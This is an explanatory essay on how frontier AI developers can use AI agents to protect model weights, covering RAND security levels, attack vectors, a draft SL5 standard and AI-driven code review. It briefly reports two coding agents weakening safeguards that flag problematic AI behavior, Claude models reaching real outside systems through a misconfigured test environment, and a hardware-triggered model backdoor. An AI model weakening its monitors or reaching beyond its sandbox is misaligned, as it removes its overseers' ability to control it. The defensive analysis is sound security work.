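# Using AI labor to secure a frontier AI developer's model weights and infrastructure

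## What AI developers must protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the files containing the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Governments with strong intelligence services have good reason to want the weights, and organizations with far more practice at keeping secrets, including US intelligence agencies, have failed to protect theirs. Unlike earlier targets of espionage, developers can use their own AI systems for a growing share of security work.

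### What weights are and where the copies sit

A model's weights are the numbers it adjusts during training in response to enormous amounts of data. The finished weights determine how it turns an input into an output, and they are the product of nearly everything the company spent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of most of this field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs but needs computers to run the model, and running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, by RAND's estimate (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

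A thief who has the files can also train the model further, and the owner cannot recall the copies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale, and that a rival state could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

The large size of the weights, which reach terabytes for frontier models, helps the defender. Copying one terabyte out takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second, so defenders can watch for large transfers and slow them by limiting bandwidth. These measures don't protect the key that decrypts the files, which is small enough to leak through almost any channel.

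The weights would be easier to guard if they stayed in one place. RAND lists five environments that need protection:

- the machines that train the model
- the research environment, where staff modify trained models
- the servers that run the model for the company's own use
- the servers that answer paying customers over the internet
- the machines of outside organizations that run the model themselves.

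Some of this hardware is in cloud providers' data centers. Other copies of the weights include backups, leftover training snapshots, and temporary copies that researchers made and forgot. A developer can't keep its best model offline, because its business depends on taking queries from the public and answering them at any hour.

### Theft, tampering and stolen ideas

Weight theft means copying a model's weights out of the developer's control without permission. In tampering, the attacker changes the weights, or the training that produces them, and the owner keeps using a model that no longer behaves as the owner believes. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm CertiK of a hidden backdoor that makes an AI agent take actions only when the model runs on particular hardware. RAND's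 study covers tampering only where it is a step toward theft, such as tampering with a model that a company relies on to detect malicious network traffic. That kind of tampering matters more once AI agents do much of the security work.

Research ideas are harder to contain than either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valuable training technique may be simple enough to give away in an overheard phone call. A thief who steals weights has a working model at once, while one who steals a technique needs computers and engineers to apply it, but the technique may then improve several generations of models. A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. US agencies say six China-based firms have done this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI,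 CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into classes by "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to stop attacks of that class.

| Class of operation | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
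|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking tools | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
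| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

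The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so one intelligence service can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. The security level a developer needs therefore depends on how badly some government wants its model. The developer can't observe that interest directly, and it presumably grows as the models improve.

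An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems. RAND was referring to people, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher, and grouped them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An AI agent with permissions on the company's network now also fits the definition.

The table's wording weakens at the bottom because RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, sketches purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with devices that let data pass in only one direction. The tradeoffs are limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND's experts also disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against all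 attackers, while others thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement and the lack of public data on how such systems perform against the attackers they are meant to stop, SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed targets.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND also cataloged nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in all, each a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Many rely on a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender does not know about and so has not fixed. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cases below come from RAND's collection, and most concern ordinary companies and agencies because little public information exists about attacks on AI developers.

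| Category | Vectors | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | A hacker got into Uber in 2022 with targeted deceptive messages |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The SolarWinds attackers forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud |
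| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token with overly broad permissions |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers extracted one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers recovered decryption keys from a computer's electrical emanations, from outside the room, with $3,000 of equipment |
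| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade |

Stolen credentials are an easy way into an organization's systems, and AI is making this kind of attack easier. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the attackers took more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organizations, including SoftBank and Harvard.

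Strength in one row of the table does not make up for weakness in another. A company with flawless code can still lose its weights through a bribed administrator or a forgotten backup. This makes it hard to secure a company with only one kind of labor, even when that labor is plentiful.

### What a state has that a criminal group lacks

Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The difference is due partly to money and partly to powers that only governments have.

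A state can compel people to share the vulnerabilities they find. China requires anyone who finds a zero-day to disclose it to the government before telling the product's maker, so RAND expects Beijing to have access to most flaws reported by researchers in China before they are fixed. Several layers of defense may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can defeat each layer in turn, including the monitoring software meant to raise the alarm.

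States can also access communications and devices in transit, and compromise equipment before it is sold. They tap communications networks and inspect phones and laptops at airports. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which for decades sold devices with deliberately weakened encryption.

Patience matters as much as any of this. A criminal group needs a return on its investment, whereas a government can wait years for one. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet malware involved several front companies and attacks on five suppliers, partly to get a single mechanic into the plant. Attack tools can also stay usable for years. An earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day stays undiscovered by outsiders for five years after an exploit developer first finds it.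 An intelligence service that already owns the tools spends little on one more attack, which is why RAND distrusts security estimates based on what a break-in would cost from scratch.

Intelligence services also recruit insiders. They train candidates and help them into sensitive jobs, sometimes long before choosing a target, and they approach existing employees under a false flag. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might help someone posing as a campaigner for slower AI development or more openness, and the recruiter can pick whichever story suits the engineer. Threats also work, including threats against family members abroad.

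Better software addresses only some of these threats. Finding and fixing flaws quickly reduces a state's stock of zero-days, but it doesn't remove the threat from an engineer the state has recruited.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best in existence at the time, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft.

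The closest incident since then was in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On October 6 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. On October 24 attackers came back through a third-party cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and ran their own programs there. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money, and lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, adds that the company's updated notice in November listed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers among the losses.

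Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and incomplete weights may be of little use. Still, the route is instructive because the attackers used a stolen credential and then a supplier, both of which are on RAND's list. There is no sign that the attack required a state's capabilities.

I think the lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights should give little comfort if "confirmed" means "discovered and announced". Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record would therefore look roughly the same whether nobody had stolen frontier weights or a competent intelligence service had.

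### AI labor and the two questions it raises

AI labor is the work AI agents do, measured by the skilled human time it replaces or by the cost of running the agents. It has two different uses in security.

AI labor can automate work that security engineers already do, such as installing updates, reading access logs and reviewing code changes. RAND's lower security levels consist largely of such tasks. None of them is difficult alone, but it is hard to do all of them everywhere, every week.

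AI labor can also make it affordable to do security work that no company could staff with people. For SL4, RAND recommends source-code audits of all the hardware in use on devices. For SL5, it recommends mathematical verification of key hardware components, and software that comes only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. Outside code makes up a very significant portion of most organizations' software, often the majority, so fully meeting the software requirement would mean rewriting or re-examining a huge amount of it, which human teams don't attempt. If agents can do this at a tolerable price and someone can check the results, measures that looked unrealistic in 2024 become practical.

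The first open question is whether AI labor can help defenders keep up with states, since attackers have it too. RAND based its attacker budgets on human hackers, but ten people with good agents may now be able to do what used to take many more. Owning the code and the machines helps the defender, who still has to cover all nine categories of attack.

Developers also have to decide whether to use AI labor for security at all, since the same agents could research AI safety or monitor the company's own models for misbehavior. The case for putting security first depends on whether theft is the risk that would become unacceptable soonest if nothing more were done. It also depends on whether lacking the weights would hold a rival back for long, when it could still use distillation or stolen ideas.

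## Setting a security target and sorting the work AI can speed up

Before a developer assigns AI agents to security, it needs to know how far it is from its target security level and which parts of the work AI can speed up. Two of the leading developers are far from their targets, and much of their remaining work involves buildings, chips and people.

### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level RAND associates with stopping crime syndicates and insiders, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta,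 2026) puts them below SL3. The discrepancy matters little here because stopping a state takes SL4 or SL5.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

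Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the rating's precision, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because outside reviewers can miss a control that exists or credit one that exists only on paper. The rating also comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story.

By Faisal's summary, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes the company's security as not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so this includes every stronger model since. Anthropic says that every other frontier developer falls short as well, and that it is spending heavily to improve its own security. The company calls sophisticated insiders and state attackers using novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards.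 These exclusions fit the anonymous rating fairly well, because novel zero-day chains are typical of the state operations that SL4 and SL5 address, and a company that can't stop sophisticated insiders meets SL3 only partially at best.

The August edition also lists model weight security as a "blocking intervention" in its chapter on misaligned models, along with sandboxes and reviews of code changes. The same defenses therefore have to stop both a foreign intelligence service and the company's own AI.

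A smaller incident suggests that the gap also exists lower on the scale. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Their team was much smaller than the ten experienced professionals RAND assumes for a criminal-grade operation, though getting into some part of a company's network falls far short of copying its weights.

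### What SL5 would require

RAND described SL5 in outline. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public attempt to turn that outline into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together government specialists, data center operators and security staff from frontier developers. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft that they expect to revise heavily.

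The Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 today. The dates follow from the draft's main case, a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028. According to the draft, a model's value at that stage comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and states have a stronger reason to steal it.

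That assumption makes a drastic design possible. The draft puts the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated zones that each occupy a single building and hold the weights and the machines that use them. Agents can run research experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments, but any code that touches the weights must first pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature. A model that answers the public over the internet can't run on such a network, so a developer following the draft would have to keep its strongest model for internal work or serve it to customers under weaker protection.

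The requirements are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls, and fall into ten of its control families.

| Control family | An example from the draft |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people approve operations on the weights, at least one of them a designated custodian |
| Configuration management | Only approved software runs inside an enclave, and nobody writes code interactively there |
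| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | Each entrance has two interlocking doors, and at least two cleared people are present at all times |
| Program management | An insider-threat program coordinates security, legal and human resources staff |
| Personnel security | Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, with rescreening every 13 to 18 months |
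| System and services acquisition | Contracts specify the security features of AI chips before the chip design is final |
| Supply chain risk management | Staff inspect critical hardware with methods such as x-rays and electrical tests |
| System and communications protection | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave |
| System and information integrity | AI chips refuse to run code that lacks a valid signature |

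This is only part of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues left out most of the controls that existing high-security baselines already contain and began with controls that take years to put in place: facilities, hardware and the organization's capabilities, including its workforce. They chose these because nobody can add them on short notice once the need becomes urgent. A company can tighten its access rules in a week, but it can't shield an ordinary office that quickly or add a security feature to a chip it has already bought.

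The draft leaves open whether private background checks are good enough against state recruiters, or whether the government has to help. It expresses doubt that anyone can yet reliably detect training data that an adversary has doctored. It also leaves open whether long-distance links between buildings can withstand attack by a state. If they can't, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

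### Four things that hold the work up

The control families group requirements by subject, which is convenient for auditors. For planning AI labor, it is more useful to group the work by what limits its speed. For most of it, the limit is skilled attention, computing power, a management decision, or a physical or legal process that can't be rushed.

**Skilled attention.** Much security work goes undone until a competent person has time for it. Somebody has to compare hundreds of existing government controls with the company's systems, list the suppliers and their suppliers, and test each program before it enters an enclave. One of the harder tasks is checking for what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an intruder smuggles data out through a sequence of individually permitted operations. There are far more combinations of operations than a human team can examine.

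AI labor helps most here, because a developer can run many agents at once and they don't get bored. The developer still needs people or tools that can check the results, and the agents give attackers a new target. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could write code to mislead the AI systems that review it.

**Computing power.** The draft requires a developer to screen all outside data, including text, images, video, audio and code, for content designed to compromise its models. The developer must also record which detector version screened each item, so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve substantially. The speed of rescanning a frontier model's training data depends mostly on computing power. Agents can write a more efficient detector, but adding more agents doesn't speed up the scan itself, and the agents need chips too. A company can solve this problem with money,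 but the scan would use computing power that could otherwise go to training or customers.

Management has to decide which models deserve SL5 protection. It also has to decide whether the buildings should protect only against the theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas, because the draft's construction requirements depend on that choice. Other decisions affect researchers' daily work. Banning interactive coding inside the enclaves slows them down, and limiting outgoing data restricts how they use the model.

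Agents can prepare the options for such a decision in an afternoon, but the decision can still take six months. Neuberger's complaint is largely about this kind of delay. AI labor can help indirectly. If agents can rebuild the researchers' tools to work well under the new rules, executives have less to lose by adopting the rules.

**Physical and legal lead time.** In the draft, secure areas are fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, shielded against radio leakage, and generally free of windows and wireless devices. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. People have to design, build and inspect all of this.

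Chips take even longer, because designers must include the security features before "tapeout", when a finished design goes to the factory. Staff vetting for the most sensitive jobs involves interviewing the candidate and references. If private vetting proves inadequate, a new law may be needed. The draft also names California and Illinois as states where privacy rules may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. Agents can draft the plans, contracts and applications, but most of the delay comes after that.

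Many requirements mix several of these. For example, the draft calls for AI chips that can keep their memory private even when an attacker controls the computer around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because their memory protection depends on the host computer's processor, and the threat models for such commercial chips exclude physical attacks. To close the gap, engineers first have to write a specification, which takes skilled attention. The chip maker then has to agree to it, which is a decision at another company, and has to design and manufacture the chip, which is lead time. When the chips arrive, the developer tests a sample to see whether the protection works, and agents could do much of that testing. Sorting these steps separately shows both the parts that AI labor can speed up and the wait for the factory.

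### How far agents get, by task

Even for work that is waiting only for skilled attention, the speed-up varies a lot by task. The best recent measurements come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, which tracks how well coding agents do the research work the company's staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

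The differences between kinds of work were larger. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves their answers.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts the remaining 75% of the coding tasks as failures. That is a little harsh, since an unfinished attempt can still save an engineer time. But a success rate also overstates the benefit if it leaves out the cost of checking. A rough conversion from success rate to speed-up takes both into account. Suppose agents finish a share *q* of the tasks, checking each attempt costs a fraction *c* of the time a person would have needed to do the task, and staff redo every failure from scratch. The human time per task falls to *c* + (1 − *q*) of what it was, so the speed-up is

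s = 1 / (c + 1 − q).

The last column of the table assumes that checking takes a tenth of the original time. That value is a guess, and OpenAI did not measure it.

| Task | Finished without human help | Implied speed-up in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.2 times |
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 1.6 times |
| All tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 1.3 times |
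| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | 1.2 times |

The conversion is pessimistic because it treats every failed attempt as worthless, but optimistic because it assumes the checker catches every failure. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task without AI, even perfect agents can't speed up the work more than tenfold, so faster checking eventually matters more than better agents.

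OpenAI's figures are about AI research, so applying them to security takes some care. Monitoring a training run resembles reading security logs, but an intruder tries to hide, unlike a fault in a training run. The low figure for serving code is more worrying, because that code handles the weights directly and could enter an SL5 enclave only after testing. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling since March may not be entirely due to a gain in ability.

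Anthropic described a similar unevenness in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). It said its staff were already using Claude Opus 4.6 in security work, among other areas. It called the model highly capable but not fully reliable on many tasks that take a specialist hours, and reliable on a much smaller set of generally simpler tasks. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6, but OpenAI's October data still showed success on some tasks and not others.

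A security team has particular reason to check AI-written code thoroughly, because an undetected mistake in access-control code could expose the weights, whereas in most research code it leads to a failed experiment. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of October 20, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

The agents also cost money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A security program that used agents as heavily would compete with research for the same chips.

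### What a speed-up does to the schedule

A simple formula shows how much a partial speed-up shortens a whole program. Let T₀ be the program's length without AI labor, *p* the share of that time that agents can speed up, and *s* the factor by which they do so. If the pieces follow one another, the new length is

T = T₀ [(1 − p) + p/s].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster software runs when parts of it are spread across many processors. If agents speed up 60% of a five-year security program tenfold, that part takes 0.3 years instead of three. The other 40% still takes two years, so the whole program takes 2.3 years. However fast the agents become, the program can't take less than two years.

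All of these inputs are illustrative. A developer would have to estimate its own, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Share sped up (p) | Speed-up (s) | Length of a five-year program |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 times | 3.9 years |
| 60% | 3.2 times | 2.9 years |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.3 years |
| 60% | 100 times | 2.03 years |
| 70% | 10 times | 1.85 years |

OpenAI's figures imply the rough speed-ups of 1.6 and 3.2 in the table, so tenfold is a generous assumption for late 2026. Better agents save a lot of time up to about a tenfold speed-up, but going from tenfold to a hundredfold saves only about three more months. Moving another tenth of the program from the slow part to the fast part saves more than five months. A manager who already has good agents would therefore gain more by shrinking the slow part than by improving the agents further, for example by making decisions sooner or choosing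 a site that needs less construction.

The formula assumes that the pieces run in sequence, but a sensible developer would run many of them at the same time. Suppose the same program has three years of software and review work and two years of construction and procurement, and neither depends on the other. Without AI labor, the program takes three years, and construction and procurement could start up to a year late without delaying it. If AI labor speeds up the software and review work tenfold, that work takes under four months, and the program takes the two years needed for construction and procurement. Each month of delay in starting construction then adds a month to the whole program.

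AI labor therefore makes starting the slow items more urgent. A developer that began construction in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, inside the Task Force's window. If it spent 2027 on software first, because agents show quick results there, it would finish at the end of 2029, at the edge of the window, leaving no time for setbacks.

The six-month activation goal leads to the same conclusion, because anything that takes longer than six months has to be finished or nearly finished before the company decides to activate SL5. That clearly includes construction and chips. Three years of software work would fit into six months at a tenfold speed-up, but would take about eleven months at a 3.2-fold speed-up. So on today's rough numbers, a developer can't leave all of the software work until the decision either.

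A reasonable objection to starting the slow items now is that the specification isn't finished. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building. Other requirements could change too. The draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, which protects against a flaw in one supplier's product but not against a weakness in an algorithm that both use. In December 2026, as Faisal recounts, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies then urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. A company that installed its encryption devices early might have to replace them.

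The objection is strongest for parts like these, which a company has less reason to buy early because it can replace them later. It is weaker for the site, the building's shell and the chip maker's design plans. A company that waits for a final standard before starting on those will probably act too late, since adding agents later won't speed them up. Where a threshold is still undecided, a company can build to the stricter option and relax the rules afterwards, which costs money but keeps the project on schedule.

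## Finding and fixing flaws in the developer's own code

Code review is the part of the security program that a developer can hand to agents right away. The agents search the programs that run near the weights for flaws an attacker could use, and help write the fixes. Each fix may remove a zero-day that a foreign intelligence service was saving. In 2026 finding flaws became easy, and the delay moved to checking that a flaw is real, repairing it, and getting the repair onto running machines without breaking them.

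### The procedure

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes in detail how AI helps the Chrome browser's security team review code. A frontier developer could follow nearly the same steps, but would first have to decide which of its code matters.

| Step | What agents do | What a person decides | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the code | Trace which programs can read the weights or keys, or can change a program that does | Which programs may trust which | An intruder gets in through a program that isn't on the list |
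| Search | Read the code many times, with several models | How much computing power to spend | An outsider or a newer model finds a serious flaw in code the agents had passed |
| Confirm | Try a working attack on an isolated copy | Whether to pursue a suspicion that no test reproduces | Engineers lose days to false alarms, or dismiss a real flaw |
| Rank | Remove duplicates, suggest a severity, find the code's owner | What to fix first and what to leave | An attacker combines several flaws that staff ranked as minor |
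| Write the patch | Propose several fixes and criticize them | Which fix to accept | A slightly altered attack still works |
| Test the patch | Write tests and run them on every supported system | Whether the evidence justifies a release | A feature breaks, or the patch opens a new hole |
| Deploy | Install in stages and watch for crashes | When to interrupt a running service | Machines run the old code for weeks, or don't restart |

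Some entries on the list are obvious, such as the programs that load the weights into the chips, hold the decryption keys or control who may log in. Others are easy to overlook. Suppose a logging tool runs on the same machines as the weights and opens any file that another program names. Nobody thinks of it as sensitive because it has nothing to do with AI, but an intruder who controls any program that communicates with it can use it to open the weight files. Google's agents found a real flaw of this type that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had taken over one part of the browser could make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer.

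Agents can trace these connections, but they can't tell from the code alone what the programmers meant to forbid. Google therefore encourages its programmers to write short files that describe which parts of the program may trust which. A second agent uses these files to criticize the first agent's findings, without sharing its working context.

The list also has to cover settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. It traces them to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment that let the models reach the internet. A search for coding mistakes could easily miss a problem like this, because every program involved may have worked as written.

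### What the searches have turned up

DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran an early large test of automated review. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, competing teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted, roughly four in five, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The models in that contest are long out of date, but the organizers could measure the share of planted flaws found because they knew the total, which later results lack.

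AI began finding many more flaws in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

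Google had a similar experience with its own tools, fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July.

Better models may not explain all of this. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear gain in only one of two skills: exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

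The gain in discovering flaws was harder to judge. Models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for it, so Epoch AI counted the severe flaws that 21 large organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose, with up to $100 million in model usage for Glasswing alone. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

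The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its data. A frontier developer mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if the extra spending explains much of the jump, the developer can get similar results by searching its code more often with the models it already has. Google does this, partly because the same model finds different things on different runs, and it mixes open-weight and proprietary models.

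It is less clear whether such a search ever runs out of flaws. The data-transfer library curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms, as one would expect if the earlier tools had already found nearly everything that such tools can find. But flaws kept turning up in Chrome. In August, after the two record versions, Google (2026) listed another 327 security fixes in the release notes for version 152. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an attack on Chrome, found with an unreleased model, that needed a single click by the user. Chrome changes constantly, which may explain much of the difference, and a frontier developer's code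 probably resembles Chrome more than curl.

Few public figures exist on the cost per flaw, but the Glasswing budget gives a rough ceiling. If the partners had spent all $100 million on their first ten thousand severe flaws, which is unlikely, each flaw would have cost $10,000 in model usage, the bottom of RAND's price range for a zero-day. The comparison is loose because zero-day buyers usually want a working attack, and many severe flaws never become one. The $10,000 also excludes the defender's staff time, which is now the scarcer resource.

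### Separating real flaws from false alarms

Before Google automated its assessment of security reports, an employee needed five to 30 minutes for each one, and sometimes longer. Google's system now discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each remaining bug, works out when it entered the code, suggests a severity rating and sends the report to the responsible programmer, who can overrule the rating. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month, though it says the saving is hard to measure.

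False-alarm rates depend heavily on who checks the findings and which code is scanned. In Glasswing's open-source work, six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as real flaws of high or critical severity. The model overrated real flaws about three times as often as it reported nonexistent ones.

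The curl project's experience was worse. Four of the five findings in the first scan were false alarms, and the project also had trouble with OSS Scanner, a later Anthropic service. The service sends model-written reports, without human review, to projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The security vendor VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

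The share of a scanner's reports that are false rises as code gets cleaner, partly because fewer real flaws remain. Suppose a scanner raises ten false alarms in every program it reads. If a program contains 90 real flaws that the scanner can find, one report in ten is false. After engineers fix 85 of those flaws, two reports in three are false, although the scanner is no worse. A developer should expect each remaining flaw to take more staff time as its code gets cleaner, and should not treat a rising share of false reports as a sign that the search has stopped working.

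The best way to check whether a suspected flaw is real is to try to exploit it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should attack their own systems in controlled settings to learn which flaws an adversary could use. In the logging example, an agent would put a dummy file on a test machine and try to read it through the logging tool. Success would show that the flaw is real, but failure wouldn't rule it out, because the agent may not have been skilled enough to exploit it.

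That is why the clear gain in exploitation matters for defense. In February, Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must trigger historical flaws in large programs. By June, Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. Epoch AI also attributed Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate partly to its skill at building attacks.

Agents that build attacks need strong confinement. Google's search agents run on locked-down machines without general internet access, even though they only read code. An agent that runs live attacks needs at least as much isolation, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

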